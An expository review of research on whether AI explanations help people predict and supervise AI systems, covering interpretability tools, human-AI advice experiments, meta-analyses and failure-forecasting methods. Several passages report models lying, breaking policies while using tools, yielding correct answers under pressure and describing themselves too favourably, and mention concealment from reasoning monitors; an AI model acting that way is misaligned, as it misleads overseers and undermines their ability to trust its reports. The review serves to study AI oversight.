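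Another language model then had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. It could use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, including a sparse autoencoder. None of them improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that somebody with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens, which is the same remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues proposed for attributions.

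Training may improve models' accounts of their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Training them to write explanations had mixed results. Good results in narrow tests may not hold more broadly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) improved results by 35 percentage points when the researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on more general questions.

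### Long, open-ended and agentic tasks

In almost all these experiments, the predictor guesses a short answer, and the guess is either right or wrong. Mayne and colleagues regard extending their measure to free text as an open problem. Nobody could predict a ten-page report word for word, so an experimenter would have to choose which of its properties to have predictors guess, such as its recommendation or whether it cites an invented source. An explanation might help a predictor with one of these but not the other.

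Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are even harder to predict because what they do next depends on what happens along the way. Explanations may also become less useful as the situation differs more from the one they explained. When Mayne and colleagues let the two people in a pair differ in more features, up to five, the normalized gain fell steadily.

Experiments on whether models can predict their own behaviour give some indirect evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying, or breaking a policy while using tools, then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in pattern.

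The correlation rose to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when the same model answered about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself, and 0.35 when Blandfort and Pawar averaged other models' predictions about themselves. Models also described themselves too favourably, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

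In the two sets of policy tests with tool-using agents, the models' predictions about themselves had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, somewhat better than their predictions about agents in general. Other models' self-descriptions did about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models saw only the opening situation, so part of the difficulty may be forecasting a long interaction. *AgentHabit* (2026) reports a similar weakness in everyday agent tasks, where 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour and often failed to identify their most common behaviour.

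These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because a model's explanation of one answer can help to predict its answer to a nearly identical question even if the model cannot forecast its behaviour in general. But an agent's supervisor needs an explanation of one step that helps to predict the following steps. None of these experiments tested whether seeing an agent's explanation partway through a long task improves an observer's predictions of the rest.

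Researchers also do not know whether explanations stay useful when a model has a reason to conceal something. The models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment had no obvious incentive to misreport why they expected a saleswoman to resign. Mayne and colleagues say it is an important unanswered question how such harmless cases relate to deliberate concealment. The answer matters to laboratories that monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

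## Experiments in which people decide with an AI's advice

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model can usually see its recommendation, so she has to decide whether to follow it rather than guess what it will be. To decide well, she needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong and act on that knowledge. Experiments on AI advice test both steps together by counting how many final decisions are correct.

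Researchers call accepting wrong advice *overreliance*. A good explanation should make people accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. The number of right decisions depends on both effects, so it can rise even when overreliance gets worse.

### More right decisions, fewer caught errors

In a hypothetical task, people decide 100 cases with two possible answers, such as admitting a patient or not. The AI's advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Explanations make all the advice more convincing, so people accept 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Because there are only two answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision.

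| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Right decisions in total | 72 | 76 |

With the explanations, doctors make more right decisions overall but catch half as many of the AI's errors. An experimenter who counted only right decisions would conclude that the explanations helped, and would miss a loss that matters to a hospital relying on its doctors to catch those errors. The explanations prevent eight needless rejections but let four more AI errors through. If an accepted error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection, the explanations increase the total harm.

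People who accepted all the advice would get 80 cases right but catch none of the AI's errors. Whenever an AI is more accurate than the people supervising it, they can raise their average accuracy by giving up supervision.

Real experiments have produced the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious language model, which was right half the time. Some answers had an explanation, meaning the kind of supporting details chatbots usually add. These details may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some answers had links to sources. The last column is the average of people's accuracy when the model was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

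| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Explanations alone raised the share of right decisions by about 3 percentage points, but people caught only 17.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 21.8% without explanations. Sources improved both figures, although people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

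Overreliance would probably be lower on everyday questions. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the model's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but also listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Such contradictions were evidence of error that anyone could check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained one than when there was no explanation.

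### Advice from an AI that is no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used an AI much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. An explanation could improve results there just by making people follow the AI's advice more often, and using the AI's answers alone would have improved them further.

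Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its stated confidence. Some people also saw the words that LIME identified as counting most toward the recommended answer, and others saw the evidence for both leading answers. Some saw explanations that a person had prepared. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, a level they could not reach by copying the AI.

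On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two. Human-made explanations did no better than automatic ones, so the poor quality of automatic explanations cannot fully account for this.

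This small average effect combined two larger, opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who could read the model's formula corrected its worst errors less.

On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognize the AI's mistakes about books without help and so learned to rely on it less.

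People could already learn much of what they needed from the AI's confidence. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight errors, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this by showing the evidence for both answers only on those 25 reviews. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI on those reviews could not help much by itself, because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25.

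### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The participants in these experiments were ordinary internet users. Clinicians know more about their task than these participants did, and regulators have hoped that this knowledge would help clinicians recognize an AI's faulty reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

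The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested this hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

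Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the regions that had influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

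Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy they lost with the biased models, but this gain was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

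These heatmaps showed the fault, but many clinicians still did not act on it. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Any doctor could read the asthma rule and object to it, but no one can tell from a bright patch over the collarbones that the model is responding to age. Colin and colleagues' fox heatmaps had the same limitation. With only three cases, clinicians also had little chance to notice a pattern.

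Even when no one has tampered with the model, showing people a heatmap may improve their accuracy little beyond showing them the model's prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the heatmap always came last.

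### Right advice with a wrong explanation

A model can also give the right answer with an explanation that doesn't support it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested how such explanations affect people while they have the AI's help and after they lose it. Their 160 participants classified photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone.

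The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers used only cases where its answer was right. One group saw explanations that fitted the answer. Another saw explanations that didn't fit, because the researchers had instructed the model to produce them. These are the percentages of right answers, with 40 people in each group:

| Help in the middle stage | With the help | Afterwards, alone |
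|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Advice only | 87.9 | 65.4 |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Advice with incorrect explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 |

While they had the AI's help, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones. The advice was always right, so they made mistakes only when they rejected it. Someone who knew enough about Art Deco to see that an explanation was wrong might reasonably have distrusted the answer too.

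Spitzer and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that incorrect explanations also impair people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. The two explanation groups differed by 9 points, or about half a building per person. The p-value was 0.043 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.085 after it, above the usual limit of 0.05. People given incorrect explanations also did almost as well as those given only the advice, and 12 points better than those given no help.

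Participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. The group with incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly below the 62.4% of the group that had seen advice alone. This suggests that some people had picked up false ideas about the styles even though they gave mostly right answers. Such ideas could reduce safety later, because a supervisor who misunderstands the task would struggle to catch the AI's errors. The experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, so it cannot show whether the false ideas persist.

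### Heatmaps that show where to look

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 48 of its workers to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. All the workers saw the same images and scores, but one randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that highlighted the suspected defect.

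A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faulty cases that people identified and the share of sound cases that they passed.

| Measure (%) | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
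|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The AI alone scored 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. Both groups did slightly better than the AI with heatmaps and worse without them.

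Only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's errors. Like the people in the invented example, the radiologists followed more of the right advice, overruled less of the wrong advice, and became more accurate on average. They found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. By these figures, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 14 without.

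Even the factory result is weak evidence on whether heatmaps help people catch an AI's errors. The AI's scores imply that it made only five errors on the 200 boards, two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers with heatmaps overruled an average of 4.8 of these errors, and workers without them overruled 4.3. Those with heatmaps also followed about ten more correct predictions each, which accounts for nearly all of their improvement. The X-ray experiment also included five AI errors, and the average number that radiologists overruled fell from 2.9 without heatmaps to 2.5 with them.

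The heatmaps probably helped the workers by showing them where to look. The workers spent about five seconds on each image and had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. With a heatmap, they could quickly check whether a component was missing at the highlighted spot, but with only a low score they had to search the entire board. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, who gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps. This result fits the same explanation, because people need little expertise to compare two pictures of the same spot.

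If so, the workers may have benefited from learning the location of a suspected defect, whether or not they understood how the AI works. The heatmap gave them this location and the score did not, although Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap contains no extra information from the AI's point of view, since the score is the same in both groups. A plain arrow pointing to the suspicious component might have worked just as well, but the experiment had no comparison group that received one.

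The biased models in Jabbour's experiment offered nothing comparable, because a clinician could not tell from the highlighted bones whether the patient had pneumonia. In an earlier experiment of this type, heatmaps produced a gain of only 1.5 points with the accurate model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that another reason for this small gain is that the participants had also seen systematically biased explanations, which may have reduced their trust in the good ones.

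### Averages over many experiments

Selected experiments from this collection could support almost any view of explanations, so it helps to look at averages. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, usually after dividing each difference in performance between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.5 means the average person in one group performed half a standard deviation better than the average person in the other.

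*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people with no support, with an effect of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This comparison doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the advice alone could have produced the whole improvement.

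A more informative comparison is with people who had the same kind of advice without explanations. The effect was then 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where the standard deviation among people with AI help was 5 or 6 percentage points, this would be about half a percentage point.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which depends partly on whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they excluded participants afterwards. In studies at low risk, the effect of adding explanations was 0.05 and not significant, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The effect was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk, so the true average may be smaller than 0.09. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

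Five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation between results, and without them the average was still only 0.10. This suggests that large benefits like those at the Siemens factory are unusual. Haag also measured performance only by accuracy, so the results cannot show whether explanations made people better or worse at catching errors.

Other researchers measure *human-AI synergy*, which is how much better a person and an AI do together than whichever of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found an average synergy of −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, then, the combination did worse than the better of the two. Synergy was positive when people alone outperformed the AI and negative when the AI alone outperformed people.

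*AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work with AI agents that search for new studies, extract their results and update the average. Its estimate of the synergy is also negative, at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This may be lower than the earlier estimate because newer experiments use better AI, which makes it harder for a person to add anything, though the two intervals overlap a good deal.

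Haag's positive figures and Vaccaro and colleagues' negative one can all be true because they compare assisted people with different things. Suppose the people in the invented example get 65 of the 100 cases right without AI. Their 76 correct decisions with explanations then look good, modest or bad, depending on the comparison. The middle column of the table counts correct decisions, and the last column is in standard deviations.

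| Comparison | Invented example | Average over experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no support | 76 − 65 = +11 | +0.52 (Haag) |
| Explained advice and unexplained advice | 76 − 72 = +4 | +0.09 (Haag) |
| Person with AI and the better of the two alone | 76 − 80 = −4 | −0.23 (Vaccaro and colleagues) |

The drop from eight caught errors to four does not appear in any of these comparisons. The average in the last row, from Vaccaro and colleagues, also includes experiments without explanations, so it does not measure the effect of explanations.

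### Learning whether the advice was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this pessimistic picture partly reflects how researchers design their experiments. They re-examined the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition.

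The average synergy was −0.31 when people had explanations but no outcome feedback, and +0.30 when they had both. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations.

The two might plausibly work best together. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system highlighted punctuation whenever its answer was wrong. Even if the highlights mean nothing to a person at first, she can discover what they mean if she then learns the right answers. Likewise, a clinician who learned each patient's true diagnosis might eventually notice that the pneumonia model was unreliable whenever its heatmap highlighted bones.

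The change of sign is uncertain. The estimate of +0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true synergy could be negative. It is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, where the interval is −0.48 to −0.11. The estimated difference between the two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

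The re-analysis is also correlational. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues had to compare different studies. Those that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks or an AI whose errors were easier to notice. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of 12 other study characteristics, and the effects kept the same direction. This makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded, or several differences acting together.

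Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows how such a comparison could mislead. Participants given explanations and feedback did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. But participants given feedback without explanations did just as well. The synergy therefore did not depend on the explanations, though it may have depended on the feedback or on using an AI about as accurate as its users.

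An experiment that randomly varied both feedback and explanations could settle the matter. If Berger and colleagues are right, the practical question would be how soon people learn the outcomes. A factory can test a rejected circuit board the same day, but a radiologist may not learn for months that she missed a lesion, and the surgeon in Véliz and colleagues' example never finds out that the tumour he removed was harmless. Without prompt feedback, people would have to learn a system's weaknesses another way, for instance from someone who has studied where it fails.

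## Experiments that forecast when a system will fail

Someone who has studied a system's errors can tell its users where to expect more of them. A program can also estimate how likely the system is to be wrong in each case. Both methods aim to predict performance directly. An explanation of a single output helps predict performance only if the reader can tell from it whether the output is right.

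### Predicting an AI's success and a person's

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, measured how well people can predict success without any such help. They used a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds and succeeded in 10.5% of them. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but did not find out which guesses were correct.

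The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human operator succeeded equally often. Half the experiment's conditions told participants who was flying. These are the percentages of correct guesses:

| Landing | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, participants knew who was flying | 61.6 | 69.8 |
| Failed, participants knew who was flying | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Successful, participants did not know | 58.6 | 65.6 |
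| Failed, participants did not know | 57.5 | 66.2 |

People predicted the AI's results less accurately in every row. Guessing "success" every time would have been correct for about 60% of the AI's landings, slightly more often than the participants' predictions were, although the participants could hardly have known this without feedback.

The gap appeared even when people didn't know whether a human or the AI was flying, so prejudice about AI cannot explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the AI's unusual strategy. Human pilots tended to steady the spacecraft above the landing pad and then descend, whereas the AI landed outside the flags and slid along the ground into position.

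Participants mistakenly estimated that they had predicted both pilots equally well. Better players were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. A supervisor's skill at a task may therefore be a poor indicator of how well they can predict an AI that does the task differently.

Kandul and colleagues conclude that where control depends on prediction, an AI may be harder to control than another person. They don't conclude that people should replace AI, because an AI often performs better, which may outweigh the loss of predictability. The experiment used only one game, which was new to most participants. No group was told that the sideways slide was normal, and people who knew this might have predicted the AI much better.

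People also have trouble predicting how language models will perform. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people were only marginally better than random guessing at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. It also cites research in which people who had seen some of a model's answers overestimated how well it would do on later questions.

### Telling people about a weakness

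The simplest remedy is to tell people in advance where the system fails. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, tested this in two experiments on operator work, where conditions keep changing and people have to keep responding. One group learned about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them, and another used the same AI without this information. The informed group performed better, particularly when the AI made an error. After using the system, both groups trusted it about equally.

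Safety requires this pattern, whereas many of the explanations in earlier experiments improved average results without helping people catch errors. But the researchers already knew the weakness, which somebody would first have to find in a real system.

General warnings seem to help much less. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time and influential words highlighted using LIME. Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups had a training session in which they examined eight more reviews, corrected the AI's highlights, judged whether its advice was right, and received feedback.

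After training, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy didn't improve either. Across the whole experiment, they thought the AI was right about 5.8 reviews in ten, when it was right about eight.

He and colleagues suspect that early exposure to the AI's mistakes left a bad impression. The training design offers another explanation. The AI was right on only four of the eight training reviews, which made it look much less accurate than it was. People could learn from this to trust it less, but not when to distrust it, because nothing in the session identified a type of review on which it usually failed.

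### A second model trained on the first one's mistakes

A program can help find a model's weaknesses. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) started with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted whether a Californian earns more than $80,000 a year, and was right for 80% of people outside its training data.

The researchers then replaced each person's income in the training records with a label for whether the forest had been right about that person. They balanced the right and wrong cases and trained a single decision tree to predict the new labels. The tree sorts people into groups by attributes such as education and working hours, and for each group the researchers counted how often the forest had been right. A program forecasts the forest's accuracy for a new person by following the branches to that person's group and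 looking up the group's figure.

The tree's forecasts of whether the forest was right were correct only 66% of the time. The tree had learned from the forest's mistakes on the records used to train the forest, where the forest's error rate was 10%, compared with 20% on new people. The tree may therefore have missed some kinds of error that appear only with new people.

In the experiment, 272 people each judged 40 incomes after ten practice judgments. They learned after every decision whether they had been right, and Berger and colleagues associate this feedback with better results from explanations.

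| Help from the AI | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0 |
| Prediction | 79.0 |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5 |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. These groups made about 1.4 and 1.0 more correct decisions out of 40 than people who saw only the prediction.

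The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both suitably low in four and both misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure accepted fewer of the AI's errors when the figure was low and more when it was high. A forecast of failure can therefore cause people to rely too much on the AI. Because the researchers chose the even split, the experiment doesn't show how often such forecasts would mislead people in practice.

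Behzad and colleagues conclude that the tree's figures helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers worried that the tree would overwhelm participants, so they showed only a percentage and not why the AI might be wrong. The experiment therefore tested a readable model's forecast, but not the reasons the model could have supplied.

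### Rules taught before use

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, did put the weaknesses into words. Their method has four steps:

1. People do the task with and without the AI. The researchers record who makes which errors and when people follow the AI's advice.
2. An algorithm represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together. It searches for regions where people follow the AI although they would do better alone, or ignore it although it would do better.
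3. A language model describes each region. In one example, it first described a region as highways at night in various kinds of weather. The algorithm then looked for cases that fitted the words but lay outside the region, and found a city street at night with many cars. After two revisions, the description specified an uncongested highway.
4. Users practise on an example from each region and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule for the whole region, for instance to ignore the AI on highways at night, and can look through more examples.

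The researchers tested the rules on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Some people, with or without the lessons, saw a recommendation beside each case to use or ignore the AI. The table gives the percentages of right answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
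|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Everyone who had the AI's help also saw an explanation of each output, either a box around the suspected traffic light or a sentence justifying the answer. People who had the boxes but no lessons did no better on the traffic lights than they did alone. The lessons added 5.4 percentage points, an effect of about 0.55 standard deviations based on the reported test statistic, compared with Haag's average of 0.09 for adding explanations to advice. But this is a single result, and the lessons did not help on the exam questions.

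Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed there because the AI was much better than the people and justified its answers convincingly. Some of the rules were also too vague to use. One rule recommended ignoring the AI because it was often wrong about topics including algebra, biology and public relations. This rule appeared beside a question about which trait a child might inherit from his father, which the AI had correctly answered with "a gap between the teeth".

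It is also unclear how much the wording of the rules contributed to the success with traffic lights. Another group, which practised with feedback but received no descriptions, scored 80.4%. A different algorithm had chosen its examples. This group did not improve significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that practice alone was not enough. But it scored only 2.2 points lower than the group that received descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

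### Confidence scores and sets of answers

Developers can use confidence scores to forecast failures without describing a system's weaknesses. They can often improve the calibration of these scores by checking them against past cases. If a model was right only 70% of the time when it gave 90% confidence, they can replace 90% with 70%.

Calibration is not enough to identify errors. The bank's second model, for example, was right about 80% of applicants, with no pattern in its mistakes. If it stated 80% confidence for every applicant, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the loan officer would still not know which predictions to check. A useful score must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC measures how reliably the score does this, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

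Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that different methods of measuring a language model's confidence in its answers agree poorly and only partly indicate whether an answer is right. Training a model on human feedback, a standard way of making it more helpful, can make its confidence less reliable.

*Conformal prediction* converts scores like these into sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Suppose a hospital wants a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one for at least 90% of patients. It takes 99 earlier patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records it did not use to train the model. Each patient's error score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. If the 90th lowest score is 0.85, the hospital lists for each new patient every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient to whom the model gives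 probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for heart failure and 0.10 for chronic lung disease, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds for any model, even if nobody knows how the model reaches its probabilities, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

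However, the guarantee is an average over patients. If one patient in ten came from a nursing home, the sets could include the right diagnosis for only 63% of those patients and 93% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds if new patients differ from the old ones, for example during an epidemic. The coverage of Shakhovska and colleagues' Telegram model fell in this way between January and May.

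### Programs that predict a language model's failures

An *assessor* is a separate program that predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a particular task. If its only input is the question, it can make this prediction before the system answers. An operator can then reject the question, send it to a better system or ask a person to supervise. Software can reject or redirect questions automatically, so control doesn't depend on a person understanding an explanation and acting on it.

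*PredictaBoard*, a benchmark from researchers who also work on the programme set out in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, measures how many questions an operator can safely leave to a model when an assessor screens them. The bank's first model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones. If the bank tolerates errors in 10% of automated decisions, an assessor that uses this pattern can leave the 500 salaried applicants, half the total, to the model. At that tolerance, the bank could not use its second model at all, because no group of applicants has an error rate below 20%. If the bank tolerated 20% errors, the second model could decide all 1,000 cases.

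Pacchiardi and colleagues used a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions to train 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models. Each assessor predicted whether its model would answer a question correctly. Most had an AUC close to 0.5, which is the level of chance, and only a few approached 0.7. If 20% of answers could be wrong, the best pairs of model and assessor could handle many questions, which is unsurprising because the best model was right 75% of the time without screening. The number fell drastically when the limit was 10%, and it was close to zero for every pair when the limit was below 5%.

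Results were worse when the researchers tested the same assessors on a different collection of questions. The best pairs also changed, so an operator who chose a pair for its results on familiar questions might choose badly for unfamiliar ones.

These experiments use questions with known answers. An agent's failures may be harder to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a report that nobody could reliably predict the failures of an agent that writes software.

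### Ability profiles

The assessors in *PredictaBoard* relied on general statistical features of the text, which may be one reason they did poorly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) uses features that people can understand. It rates how much each question demands of whoever answers it, on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or above". The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other people's minds. A story that tests whether the reader recognizes somebody's false belief might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

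Some scales measure other kinds of difficulty. For example, a question made up of ten easy sums has a high "volume" if all ten must be right. Another rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. A language model followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all these scales.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Suppose a model's ability profile on four scales is 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile predicts failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

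To make more accurate forecasts, the researchers trained a random forest on the ratings and each model's record of success. They compared it with two assessors that worked from the text of the question. One used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a language model they had trained for the purpose. The table shows the average AUC across the 15 models, with more accurate models given more weight.

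| Test questions | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

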